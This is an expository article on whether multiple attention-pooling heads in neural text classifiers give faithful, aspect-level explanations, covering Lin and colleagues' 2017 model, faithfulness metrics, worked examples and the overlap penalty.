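# Attention heads as built-in explanations in neural text classifiers

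## What separate attention patterns are meant to explain

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as a topic for a news story or a number of stars for a restaurant review. Most current classifiers are neural networks. They learn from labelled examples how to turn words into long lists of numbers and those lists into a label, and nobody can tell by looking at the numbers why a particular text got its label. To address this, researchers have tried giving the classifier several attention heads, each of which produces its own pattern of emphasis over the words. They hope that each head will pick out one topic that a person could name.

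A classifier might give three stars to the review "The pizza was excellent, but the waiter was rude". A list of important words (excellent, rude) helps somewhat, but the reader still has to work out what each word describes and how it affected the rating. A better explanation would show that the praise for the food raised the rating and the complaint about the service lowered it.

Food and service are examples of aspects, which are topics or properties that a person can name and that bear on the label. *A Review of Datasets for Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis* (2022) splits an opinion about a pizza into the target (the pizza), the aspect it belongs to (food), the phrase that carries the opinion, and whether the opinion is positive or negative. Mixed reviews test whether a model can keep aspects apart, but for a long time they were scarce in the standard data. *A Challenge Dataset and Effective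 Models for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that most sentences in earlier datasets had a single aspect, or several aspects with the same sentiment. A model can do well on such sentences by judging the sentence as a whole. The paper's new dataset contains only sentences with at least two aspects and conflicting sentiments.

### From words to a score

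The usual classifier works in five steps, which Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) write out for several kinds of network in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*.

1. The program cuts the text into words or pieces of words.
2. It looks up a word vector for each one, a list of numbers that is the same wherever the word occurs.
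3. An encoder turns the word vectors into hidden states, one per word, which also carry information about the surrounding words.
4. A pooling step combines the hidden states, however many there are, into a sentence representation of fixed size.
5. A final layer turns that representation into one score per class, and a function called softmax rescales the scores into probabilities.

Two kinds of encoder matter most here. A bidirectional recurrent network processes the sentence word by word, once in each direction, updating a running summary as it goes. A word's hidden state joins the two summaries at that word. A transformer, such as the pretrained model BERT, updates every word's vector using all the other words at once, and does so over many layers. (Transformers have their own attention heads inside these layers, but the heads discussed here sit on top of the encoder and do the pooling.)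 With either encoder, the hidden state for "rude" in our review contains some information about "waiter", and probably about "pizza" too.

Pooling is where attention comes in. The simplest way to pool would be to average the hidden states, counting every word equally. An attention head takes a weighted average instead. It computes a relevance score for each hidden state, using parameters that it learned in training, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that are positive and sum to 1. With hidden states h₁ to hₙ and attention weights α₁ to αₙ, the sentence vector is

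c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

Suppose the head gives "excellent" and "rude" weights of 0.4 each, and the other seven words 0.2 in total. Then four fifths of the weight in the average falls on two hidden states. Shading each word by its weight produces a heat map that looks a lot like an explanation.

But the single map shades "excellent" and "rude" equally dark and doesn't show that they belong to different topics. The average also blends their hidden states into one vector. Lin, Feng and colleagues (2017) argued in *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* that a single weighted average usually captures one component of a sentence, while a long sentence may have several, as when "and" joins two clauses. So they used several heads, each with its own weights, and passed the classifier a matrix with one row per head (the next section gives the formulas). Each row has its own heat map.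 In the ideal case for our review, one map would shade "pizza" and "excellent" and the other "waiter" and "rude".

Lin and colleagues made a weaker claim. They described each row as reflecting an "aspect, or component of the semantics", and said that the heat maps give hints about what each row encodes. They trained the model on star ratings for Yelp reviews, with no labels linking any head to a topic such as service.

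Heat maps labelled with aspect names are still used as explanations. *BanglaSentNet* (2025), a sentiment model for Bangla reviews, includes one for each aspect. In the map for quality, the word for "excellent" has the highest weight, 0.250, as one would hope. In the map for service, a word meaning "trustworthy" gets 0.233, and a word meaning "rate" or "price" gets 0.250. The paper takes this map as a sign that the model is sensitive to good service. I doubt this reading, because someone who saw only the weights might well have labelled the map "price".

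Real text is also hard to divide cleanly by aspect. In *Multi-Dimensional Explanation of Target Variables from Documents*, Antognini, Musat and Faltings (2019) coloured the words of one beer review by the aspect that a plain attention model tied them to (appearance, smell, taste or palate). The colour changed 56 times, compared with three times for their own model, whose training rewards long unbroken stretches. They also give a hotel sentence, "The room was large, clean, and close to the beach", in which "room" belongs to three aspects at once: the room itself, cleanliness and location. A method that forbade any overlap between heads would therefore get this sentence wrong.

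### Built-in and post hoc explanations

Attention weights appeal to people partly because the classifier must compute them to reach its prediction, so the explanation requires no extra computation or second program. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines the wider family of self-interpretable networks as those that produce an explanation together with a prediction. Such networks are also called "inherently interpretable" or "explainable by design".

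A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model. LIME, a well-known example, makes many altered copies of a text, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple model to the results to score each word's local influence. In an example from the software library *Interpreto* (2025), a BERT model that recognises emotions predicts joy for the sentence "we are thrilled to present you interpreto!", and LIME traces this mainly to "thrilled". LIME needs no access to the inside of the model, but it has to run the model many times, and its approximation may be poor.

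Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against assuming that built-in explanations are more faithful than post hoc ones, and argue that both should face the same tests. Ji and colleagues, who are sympathetic to built-in designs, caution that adding a part to a network to represent how much each feature contributes does not guarantee that its values mean this after training. The values may encode accidental correlations or depend on interactions among many features. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, list decision trees and sparse linear models as inherently explainable, but treat whether attention explains anything as an open debate, which a later section discusses.

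### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg separate two easily confused properties of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing it is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its prediction.

An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Suppose our review also mentions the restaurant's name, Bella Roma, and nearly every Bella Roma review in the training data had a low rating, so the classifier has learned to predict a lower rating for any text containing the name. A heat map that shades "waiter" and "rude" would seem plausible to most readers, but it would be unfaithful because it leaves out the name. A heat map that shades "Bella Roma" would look like a malfunction to the same readers, but it would be faithful and much more useful to whoever has to fix the classifier.

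An explanation can also help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the content-word highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model worked. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so someone can always find an input where a method fails, and the practical question is whether the method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

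### Measuring the two properties

The standard measures apply to a rationale, a set of words offered as the reason for a label. To get a rationale from attention weights, researchers usually keep the few words with the highest weights.

Plausibility is measured by comparing the model's rationale with the words that people marked. Precision is the share of the rationale's words that people also marked. Recall is the share of the marked words that appear in the rationale. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and is high only when both are. If a person marks "pizza", "excellent", "waiter" and "rude", and the rationale contains "excellent", "but" and "rude", then precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4 and F1 is about 0.57. These scores don't measure faithfulness, since the person marked the words without knowing how the model works.

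For faithfulness, the most common tests delete words and run the classifier again. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, fixed the two definitions that most later work uses:

- Comprehensiveness is the probability of the predicted class on the full text, minus its probability once the rationale is gone. Higher is better: the model needed those words.
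- Sufficiency is the probability on the full text, minus the probability on the rationale alone. Lower is better: those words were enough.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, give a small example. A model is 0.7 confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive. Without the rationale its confidence falls to 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. If the rationale alone gave 0.65, sufficiency would be 0.05. (Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, and they are not alone in this, so it pays to check the direction before comparing papers.)

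The two tests can rank two explanations of the same prediction in opposite orders, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. If a review calls the pizza excellent, the pasta delicious and the wine superb, "excellent" alone may be enough for a high score, but deleting it changes little because the other two words are also strong praise. In "The food was not bad", deleting "not" may lower the score sharply, but "not" alone doesn't support any particular rating. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), which compares explanations across languages, treats evidence that is enough but not needed as a warning sign, because it may summarize the text neatly without being what drove the decision.

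Measurements also show that the more plausible explanation can be the less faithful one. On movie reviews, DeYoung and colleagues scored every word of a text by its attention weight and, separately, by LIME, for the same classifier. Attention agreed better with the human marks, scoring 0.417 against LIME's 0.280 on a measure that summarizes precision and recall across all cut-offs. LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, with 0.187 against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. LIME led on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets, though in two of them it also agreed better with the human marks.

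In a deletion test, a fall in the classifier's score can reflect the strangeness of the input as well as the loss of evidence, because nobody writes reviews with the key words missing and the classifier may never have been trained on anything like them. Hsia and colleagues exploited this by wrapping a classifier in a detector that recognises cut-up text and then returns whatever score improves the test result. On movie reviews, comprehensiveness for attention-based rationales rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the classifier's accuracy on ordinary reviews did not change. This manipulation was deliberate, but it shows that a high comprehensiveness score need not mean a better explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds that deletion can remove useful context and that each test probes only one kind of dependence, and recommends treating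 the tests as specific diagnostics to read alongside other evidence. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) applies a gentler variant to hate speech classifiers, disturbing each word according to its attention weight so that no cut-off is needed.

### Four claims in one hope

The hope that several attention heads will explain a classifier combines four separate claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

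One claim is that the heads attend to different words. If both heads put their weight on "excellent" and "rude", the classifier produces the same heat map twice. This claim is the easiest to check because it only requires comparing the weights.

**Each head keeps one meaning that a person can name.** Two heads can differ without meeting this condition. If one head attends to whatever comes before "but" and the other to whatever comes after, they look exactly like a food head and a service head on our review. When the clauses are reversed ("The waiter was rude, but the pizza was excellent"), the heads swap topics. A single heat map therefore can't establish that a head keeps one meaning. That takes many sentences, preferably ones that mention the aspects in different orders and combinations.

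Attention weights explain a prediction only if they reflect what the prediction used, and they may not. A head could perfectly pick out the words about service in thousands of reviews and still have almost no effect on the predicted star rating, because the final layer can multiply that head's vector by numbers close to zero. The encoder also mixes information between words. As Chrysostomou and Aletras note, an attention weight refers to a word in its context, so a large weight on "waiter" may be due to "rude", which the encoder has already folded into the hidden state for "waiter".

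Attention weights are never negative, so they show how much a word is emphasized but not which class it supports. This is a serious gap in a three-star review, where "excellent" and "rude" may both matter a great deal but pull the rating in opposite directions. To assign the evidence to a class, the model has to give each word a contribution, a signed amount that the word's position adds to the score of that class. A classifier could do this without any aspects, showing that "rude" counts towards one star and "excellent" towards five without separating the service from the food.

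## How several attention heads build a sentence representation

Lin and colleagues' 2017 classifier has an encoder, a pooling step with several attention heads (the paper calls them "hops"), and an output network that turns the pooled vectors into class scores. The encoder is a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what its running summary keeps. Each direction produces u numbers for every word, so each word's hidden state has 2u. For an n-word text, the hidden states form the rows of an n-by-2u matrix H.

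A single formula then produces the weights of all the heads:

A = softmax(W₂ tanh(W₁Hᵀ))

Hᵀ is H turned on its side, so that each word is a column. The matrix W₁ converts each column into a new list of numbers, and the function tanh squeezes each of these into the range from −1 to 1. All heads share this list of features. The matrix W₂ has one row per head, and multiplying a head's row by a word's features gives that head's relevance score for the word. The softmax then runs along each row of scores, that is, over the words, so each head's weights sum to 1. A second formula does the pooling:

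M = AH

Each row of M is one head's weighted average of the hidden states. The sizes below are for the Yelp review model applied to a 100-word review.

| Matrix | Shape | Size here | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | n × 2u | 100 × 600 | one hidden state per word |
| W₁ | dₐ × 2u | 350 × 600 | learned; turns a hidden state into shared features |
| W₂ | r × dₐ | 30 × 350 | learned; one row per head |
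| A | r × n | 30 × 100 | attention weights, one row per head |
| M | r × 2u | 30 × 600 | sentence representation, one row per head |

The output network accepts only inputs of a fixed size. M meets this requirement because it has 18,000 numbers regardless of the review's length.

Two heads differ only in their rows of W₂, which have 350 numbers each. A head scores each word from that word's hidden state alone, so "waiter" can affect the score of "rude" only through the encoder. Because the softmax runs over words and not over heads, all 30 heads may give most of their weight to the same word, and a word may get almost no weight from any of them. The numbering of the heads is arbitrary. Swapping two rows of W₂, together with the output weights applied to the two resulting rows of M, would not change the classifier's predictions. So even if head 3 turned out to be a service head in one training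 run, another run might put service in head 17 or spread it over five heads.

### A worked example with two heads

Take the four-word text "food great service slow" and a model with two heads. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that each hidden state has only two numbers. The first is positive for food and negative for service, and the second is positive for praise and negative for complaint. (Real hidden states have hundreds of numbers, and few of them have a meaning this tidy.)

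| Word | Hidden state | Head 1 weight | Head 2 weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| food | (2, 0) | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| great | (0, 2) | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| service | (−2, 0) | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| slow | (0, −2) | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Head 1 would get weights of 0.4, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.05 from relevance scores of about 2.08, 2.30, 0 and 0. The softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to each score, which gives 8, 10, 1 and 1, and then divides each result by their sum, 20.

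The first row of M is the average under head 1's weights. Its first number is 0.40 × 2 + 0.05 × (−2) = 0.7, and its second is 0.50 × 2 + 0.05 × (−2) = 0.9. The same sums with head 2's weights give −0.7 and −0.9, so

M = [ (0.7, 0.9), (−0.7, −0.9) ]

The first row represents praised food and the second criticised service. With equal weights on all four words, the average would be (0, 0), because the praise and the complaint cancel out. A single head with weights of 0.4 each on "great" and "slow" and 0.1 on each of the other words would also produce (0, 0). Max pooling, a common alternative that keeps the largest value in each dimension of the hidden states, would produce (2, 2) and lose the complaint.

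A single vector can avoid such losses. An encoder that produces 600-dimensional vectors could learn to record praise for the food in some dimensions and criticism of the service in others, and one average would then preserve both. Using several heads makes this separation easier to achieve and inspect, but doesn't guarantee that the model will learn it.

The weights of 0.05 arise because a softmax never gives exactly zero. In a short text this hardly matters. But if head 1 gave the same scores of 2.08 and 2.30 to two words of a 200-word review and 0 to the other 198, those two words would together get only about 8% of the weight. To keep most of the weight on the relevant words in a long text, a head needs a wider gap between their scores and those of the irrelevant words. Brothers (2025), in *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs*, made this precise for attention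 pooling in general. If k of the input vectors matter for the task, the pooled vector best preserves them when each has a weight of 1/k and the rest have zero. Brothers proved that attention pooling approaches this ideal as the gap widens and as the scores of the relevant vectors become more alike.

### Accuracy, and how much of it the heads explain

Lin and colleagues tested the design on three tasks. In the first, the model predicts a Yelp review's star rating, from one to five. In the second, it predicts which of five age ranges a tweet's author belongs to. For these two tasks, they compared the model with a bidirectional LSTM and a convolutional network (which scans short runs of neighbouring words), each with max pooling in place of attention.

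| Task | Training texts | Test texts | LSTM, max pooling | Convolutional, max pooling | 30 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp stars | 500,000 | 2,000 | 61.99% | 62.05% | 64.21% |
| Author age | 68,485 | 4,000 | 77.40% | 78.15% | 80.45% |

The third task was SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs. Given "A man is playing a guitar" and "A man is asleep", the model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The model reached 84.4% accuracy. The best earlier system that encoded the two sentences separately reached 84.6%, and the others in the comparison scored between 80.6% and 83.4%. Newer models have since passed these scores. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) cites 90.8% for RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, and 94.7% for the best system.

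The SNLI version computes one matrix M for each sentence, multiplies each row by its own weight matrix, and then multiplies the two results element by element. Head 7's summary of the first sentence is therefore combined only with head 7's summary of the second. This makes most sense if each head picks out comparable things in both sentences, but the paper does not test whether they do.

The Yelp result is weaker evidence for multiple heads than it appears in the table. The 2.2-point lead is about 44 reviews out of 2,000, and each accuracy has a sampling error of about one point. The models also differ in size. With thirty heads, the output layer of 3,000 units receives 18,000 numbers and has 54 million weights. The LSTM baseline has a layer of the same width, but it receives 600 numbers and has 1.8 million weights.

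Later work found that plain pooling could do better than these baselines had. In *Enhancing Sentence Embedding with Generalized Pooling*, Chen, Ling and Zhu (2018) used data splits of the same sizes and trained an LSTM with max pooling that reached 65.00% on Yelp and 82.30% on age, beating the 30-head model on both. Averaging instead of max pooling gave 65.30% on Yelp. Their models also had stronger word vectors and features built from each word's letters, so this was not a controlled comparison, but those choices evidently mattered at least as much as the attention heads.

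Results on larger benchmarks are similar. In *Importance of Self-Attention for Sentiment Analysis*, Letarte, Paradis and colleagues (2018) list higher error rates for the model than for fastText on all five standard datasets of reviews, news and encyclopedia entries. FastText is a very simple classifier that essentially treats a text as an unordered bag of word vectors. On five-star Yelp ratings, the model's error rate was 36.6% and fastText's was 36.1%, while the best system in the table had 29.98%.

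A better test of the heads is to change their number and keep the rest of the model the same. Lin and colleagues did this on the age and SNLI tasks, training separate models with between 1 and 30 heads. One head performed about as well as other methods that produce a single vector. Using more heads clearly improved accuracy, but models with 10 to 30 heads performed much the same. The output layer grows with the number of heads, so even this test doesn't isolate the effect of having several patterns of attention. Chen and colleagues tried 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 heads of the same kind on SNLI and got their best result, 86.4% on the development data, with 7. Because accuracy varies so little over a wide range, it doesn't show how many aspects the texts contain. A model with 30 heads may be using 30 distinct patterns, or only a few with many near-copies.

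Chen and colleagues also show that a more flexible head can be harder to interpret. Their more flexible head gives each word a separate weight for every number in its hidden state. With five such heads and a diversity penalty, their model reached 66.55% on Yelp and 82.63% on age. But a heat map of one head then needs a row of 600 shades for each word. A word can have a high weight at some positions and a low weight at others, so the heat map doesn't show how much the head emphasises a word like "waiter" overall.

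### Two kinds of heat map

The matrix A can be drawn as a separate heat map for each row. Alternatively, adding up the rows and rescaling the total to sum to 1 gives a single map of what the heads emphasise overall.

The second map loses the information that multiple heads were meant to provide. In the four-word example, adding the two rows gives 0.45, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.55, which rescale to 0.225, 0.275, 0.225 and 0.275. The overall map is almost evenly grey, although one head concentrates on the food and the other on the service. A model whose two heads both spread their weight evenly would produce nearly the same map.

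All the Yelp maps that Lin and colleagues printed are summed in this way. They randomly chose five one-star and five five-star reviews from those on which the model was more than 80% confident, and found that the weight fell mostly on phrases with strong sentiment. In long reviews, the model missed some of these phrases. In one five-star review, much of the weight went to "so much fun" and little to "highly recommend" or the praise for the food. This is reasonable evidence that the heads together find opinion words, but it doesn't show whether one head attends to the food and another to the service. One of the one-star reviews would have made a good test, because its writer calls the food gross but admits that the waiter can be very nice. The summed map doesn't show whether the same head attended to both remarks.

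The paper shows separate maps for only one text, a tweet from the age task, and for only 6 of the 30 heads. It uses them to compare a model trained with the diversity penalty to one trained without it, and the maps are more varied with the penalty. But a tweet in an age-prediction task has no obvious aspects that different heads could each cover.

The paper established less about aspects than its phrase "extracting different aspects of the sentence" suggests, because it did not compare any head with aspect labels or with words that people had marked, and it did not test faithfulness. It describes a weight as the "contribution" of a word's hidden state, which is correct for a row of M because the row is the weighted sum of the hidden states. But the star rating comes from the output network, and the weights alone don't determine what a word contributed to that rating.

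Single examples are still common evidence. *Enhancing Hyperspace Analogue to Language (HAL) Representations via Attention-Based Pooling* (2026) supports its claim of interpretability with one apparently invented sentence about a film with brilliant cinematography and awful acting. Its only attention map gives 0.2960 to "brilliant", 0.2662 to "awful" and 0.2354 to "completely", and the classifier correctly predicts a negative review. The paper takes this as confirmation of a "holistic, context-aware reading strategy". But "brilliant", the word with the most weight, is evidence against a negative label, and the map can't show how the model still reached one.

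### How the output network mixes the heads

Even if the heads separated food from service perfectly, the explanation could still fail in the next layer, because every unit there takes all the rows of M as input. Each unit multiplies the 18,000 numbers by its own weights, adds them up, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

The four-word example shows why this is a problem. A unit might take the praise number of row 1, subtract the praise number of row 2, subtract 1, and apply ReLU. It would output 0.9 − (−0.9) − 1 = 0.8. With either row set to zero, the result would be 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, which ReLU turns into 0. The unit needs both heads to produce the 0.8, so there is no obvious way to say how much of it is due to the food and how much to the service. The real network has thousands of such units.

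Lin and colleagues describe a pruned output layer that partly avoids this mixing, although they introduced it to save memory. It divides the units into 30 groups and connects each group to one row of M, so that a unit in group 5 reads only the output of head 5. If these groups were the whole layer, each class score would be a sum of 30 terms, one per head, plus a constant. One could then read off how much head 5 had raised or lowered the score for one star. (Dividing that amount among the words would take a further step.)

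But the pruned layer also has a second set of units, which mix the heads. Each takes one column of M as input, made up of the numbers at the same position in all 30 heads' rows. The final softmax layer uses both sets. In the Yelp model, 4,500 units each use a single head and 6,000 mix all the heads. In the age model, only 750 use a single head and 12,000 mix them all.

| Task | Parameters, full | Parameters, pruned | Accuracy, full | Accuracy, pruned |
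|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp stars | 55.3 million | 4.1 million | 64.21% | 63.86% |
| Author age | 73.2 million | 2.1 million | 80.45% | 77.32% |
| SNLI | 95.0 million | 28.6 million | 84.43% | 83.16% |

On Yelp, the pruned model lost about a third of a point and stayed ahead of both baselines, which suggests that the full model's very large output layer was not the main source of its lead. On the age task, the pruned model lost more than three points and fell below both baselines, although the paper describes all the pruned models as comparable to or better than competing models.

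Pruning changed the network's size as well as its wiring, so these losses can't be attributed solely to keeping the heads apart. The age model, which lost the most, also had the fewest units per head (25, against 150 for Yelp). A fair test would use only units that take input from a single head and give them enough capacity, but the paper reports no results for such a model. The small loss on Yelp makes it plausible that a classifier could keep its heads fully apart and still perform nearly as well.

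### One weight per word, or one per pair of words

Lin and colleagues called their mechanism "self-attention". Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) used the same name for a different mechanism in *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer. Chen and colleagues call the first self-attention pooling, which reduces a sentence to a fixed number of vectors, and the second self-attention networks, which give every word a new vector that takes the other words into account.

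In a transformer, each head computes three vectors from every word: a query, a key and a value. To update "slow", the head compares the query of "slow" with the keys of all the words, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and averages the values with those weights. It does the same for every other word. Vaswani and colleagues write this as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ)V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, and dₖ is the length of a key. (Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from growing so large that the softmax puts nearly everything on one word and training stalls.) The output has one vector per word, just like the input.

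For "food great service slow", a transformer head has 16 weights, one for each ordered pair of words, including each word paired with itself. A pooling head has four. For a 200-word review, one transformer head has 40,000 weights. The encoder that Vaswani and colleagues used has eight heads in each of six layers, so it produces almost two million weights for that review, compared with 6,000 for the 30 heads of Lin and colleagues. It is hard for a person to look at so many weights at once. Vaswani and colleagues drew a few heads in full, one at a time, but in other pictures they showed only the weights for a single word. One of these pictures shows the weights used to update "making", and many of the heads attend to the distant words "more difficult".

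Attention weights on pairs of words can reveal relations that a pooling head cannot express. Letarte and colleagues, who object that Lin's model does not perform "true word-on-word attention", trained a small transformer-style classifier with one head per layer. On sentiment tasks (excluding one dataset on which the model performed poorly), about 63% of the attention weight linked words at most three places apart, such as "never" and "disappointed", which can combine into praise. On topic classification, the share was about 16%. A pooling head can give both "never" and "disappointed" a high weight, but its heat map doesn't show that the first word reverses the second.

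Attention weights on word pairs don't show which words the classifier finally relied on. A transformer encoder returns as many vectors as it receives, so the classifier has to pool them. Letarte and colleagues used max pooling, but their maps of word pairs don't show that step. Brothers notes that many designers treat the choice of pooling method as arbitrary.

Attention pooling is easy to add on top of a transformer, because a pooling head is a transformer head with a fixed query. In Lin's formula, the head's row of W₂ acts as the query, the shared features tanh(W₁h) of a word are its key, and the hidden state h is its value. A transformer computes a new query from each word, while a pooling head learns one query in training and applies it to every text. Brothers considers this a weakness, since a fixed query can't adapt when the relevant vectors change from one input to the next, and proposes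 computing the query from the input. For explanation, a fixed query is an advantage, because if the query varied with the text, there would be much less reason to expect a head to attend to service in every review.

*Set Transformer* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) builds this kind of pooling from standard transformer parts. The model learns k "seed vectors", uses them as queries over the encoder's output, and returns k vectors regardless of the number of inputs. Lee and colleagues usually used one seed. When they used several, they applied self-attention again to the k pooled vectors so that each could depend on the others. This suits their clustering task, in which the location of one cluster depends on where the rest are. In a review classifier, this step would mix the vectors for food and service before they reached the output network.

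## Why heads attend to the same words and how they are kept apart

In the classifier of Lin and colleagues, all heads score the same features of the same hidden states, and training adjusts them all to lower the same loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are. The heads start from different random parameters, but nothing requires them to stay different. If "amazing" is the best clue to a review's rating, any head that gives it more weight tends to lower the loss, so training pushes all the heads towards that word. An, Lyu and colleagues call this attention collapse in *Repulsive Attention* (2020).

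Their example is a four-star review that calls the food amazing, compares the atmosphere to a cafeteria and describes the service as "passing". The review covers three aspects, but nearly all of the model's 30 heads put most of their weight on "amazing". Chen and colleagues saw something similar in a tweet quoting Martin Luther King, where three of their five heads focused on "Martin" and the other two on "violent".

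Collapse harms pooling heads more than transformer heads. Each transformer head multiplies the hidden states by its own value matrix before averaging them, so two heads with identical weights can still extract different information. Lin's heads all average the same hidden states, so identical weights produce identical rows of M.

### A penalty on overlap

The obvious remedy is to reward the heads for being different. Lin and colleagues first tried the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Training became unstable. They suspected that maximizing many divergences at once drove too many weights towards zero. The divergence also gave a head no reason to concentrate on a few words, which they wanted as well. They therefore added a different term to the loss:

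P = ‖AAᵀ − I‖²

A is the matrix of attention weights, and AAᵀ has a row and a column for every head. The entry for heads i and j is the sum of the products of their weights on each word. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The bars and the square denote the squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squared entries of AAᵀ − I. Training minimizes the classification loss plus P times a coefficient, which was 1 for Yelp and the age task and 0.3 for SNLI.

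An off-diagonal entry of AAᵀ measures the overlap between two heads. It is 0 if they share no words and reaches 1 only if both put all their weight on the same word. A diagonal entry is the sum of one head's squared weights. It is 1 if the head puts all its weight on one word, and 1/k if it spreads its weight evenly over k words. P measures how far the diagonal entries are from 1 and the others from 0, so it grows when heads overlap or when a single head spreads its weight over several words.

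For "food great service slow", both diagonal entries are 0.40² + 0.50² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.415, and the overlap between the heads is 0.09. So

P = 2 × (0.415 − 1)² + 2 × 0.09² ≈ 0.68 + 0.02 = 0.70

The table compares this with other ways of assigning the weights.

| Weights | From spread | From overlap | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two separate heads of the example | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Both heads use head 1's weights | 0.68 | 0.34 | 1.03 |
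| Half each on "food" and "great"; half each on "service" and "slow" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| All on "great"; all on "slow" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both heads put everything on "great" | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The third row is the division a reader would probably want, with one head for each phrase and no overlap, but its P is still 0.5. The model can lower P further by dropping "food" and "service" and keeping only "great" and "slow". Those words carry the opinion, but without the other two, the heat maps no longer show what each head is about. Longer phrases raise P more. A head that spreads its weight evenly over five words adds 0.64 to P even if no other head attends to them.

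Overlap also adds little to P when heads spread their weight over many words. If two heads both spread their weight evenly over the same ten words, they are identical, but their overlap adds only 0.02 to P, while their spread adds 1.62. Overlap counts for more when there are more heads, because 30 heads have 870 off-diagonal entries, which measure overlap, and only 30 diagonal ones, which measure spread. Thirty heads that all focus on "amazing" would have a P of nearly 870, so the penalty is very effective against this kind of collapse.

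P can approach zero only if each head takes a different single word, which is impossible when there are more heads than words. With 30 heads and a 20-word tweet, P can't fall below 10, because AAᵀ has at least ten eigenvalues equal to zero and each adds 1 to P. The penalty therefore pushes some heads onto words that don't matter. *CAN* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) deals with a version of this problem in a model that computes attention weights for each of a list of named aspects. The weights for aspects that a sentence doesn't mention often fall on words like "to" and "the". *CAN* averages the weights of all the absent aspects into one row before computing the penalty, so that these aspects can share the filler words.

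P also compares heads only within one text. If the heads swapped topics in every second review, P would be exactly the same. (A later section covers tests of whether a head keeps its meaning.)

### Whether the penalty improves accuracy

Lin and colleagues trained models with and without the penalty. With the penalty, accuracy rose from 61.74% to 64.21% on Yelp and from 79.27% to 80.45% on the age task, but there was no clear difference on SNLI. In the tweet they examined, adding the penalty moved the darkest part of the summed heat map from "it", which is weak evidence of the author's age, to "mail-replies spam".

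An and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same three tasks, averaging ten training runs for each setting. The penalty lowered accuracy on the age task from 81.47% to 81.30%, or about seven tweets out of 4,000, but raised it from 69.3% to 70.2% on Yelp and from 83.79% to 84.55% on SNLI. Lin and colleagues had instead found a gain on the age task and none on SNLI. The ten-run averages are the better evidence, and they suggest an effect of less than one point. Even without the penalty, An and colleagues' Yelp model was five points more accurate than Lin and colleagues' model with it, so choices that differed between the two, such as the word vectors, again seem to matter more than the penalty.

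Even when accuracy rises, it may be because each head became more focused, not because the heads moved apart. Hu and colleagues tested these two effects separately on restaurant reviews, classifying the sentiment towards each aspect as positive, neutral or negative. They started from two existing models that use a vector for the aspect when computing attention weights. The second model also attaches that vector to every word.

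| Reviews and model | No penalty | Spread term only | Spread and overlap terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, first model | 81.24% | 82.28% | 82.81% |
| 2014, second model | 82.18% | 81.97% | 83.33% |
| 2015, first model | 73.37% | 75.62% | 76.92% |
| 2015, second model | 74.56% | 77.28% | 78.58% |

In three of the four comparisons, more than half of the total gain came from the spread term, which is unrelated to keeping heads apart. The overlap term helped in all four, but the test sets have only 800 and 582 sentences, so each accuracy figure has a sampling error of more than one point.

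Hu and colleagues applied the overlap term only to sentences whose aspects occupy separate words. They sorted the sentences by hand and found that about 85% of those with several aspects qualified. In the rest, the term would have pushed the heads away from words that several aspects share. This exception isn't possible for a model without aspect labels.

The penalty can also reduce accuracy. In *Compact Multi-Head Self-Attention for Learning Supervised Text Representations*, Mehta, Rangwala and Ramakrishnan (2019) added it to another classifier with several pooling heads, and accuracy fell on all six datasets. It fell by 0.4 to 0.5 points on two sets of Yelp reviews, but by 2.5 points on Reuters news and 2.6 on film reviews. Penalizing similarity between the heads' output vectors lowered accuracy even more, by 14 points on Reuters.

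Part of the explanation may be how this classifier computes its scores. It rescales each word's scores so that their squares sum to 1 across the heads, so every score is between −1 and 1. In a review of 118 words (the average length in one of the Yelp datasets), a softmax over such scores can give a single word at most about 6% of the weight. This prevents each head from concentrating on one word, which is what the penalty is meant to encourage.

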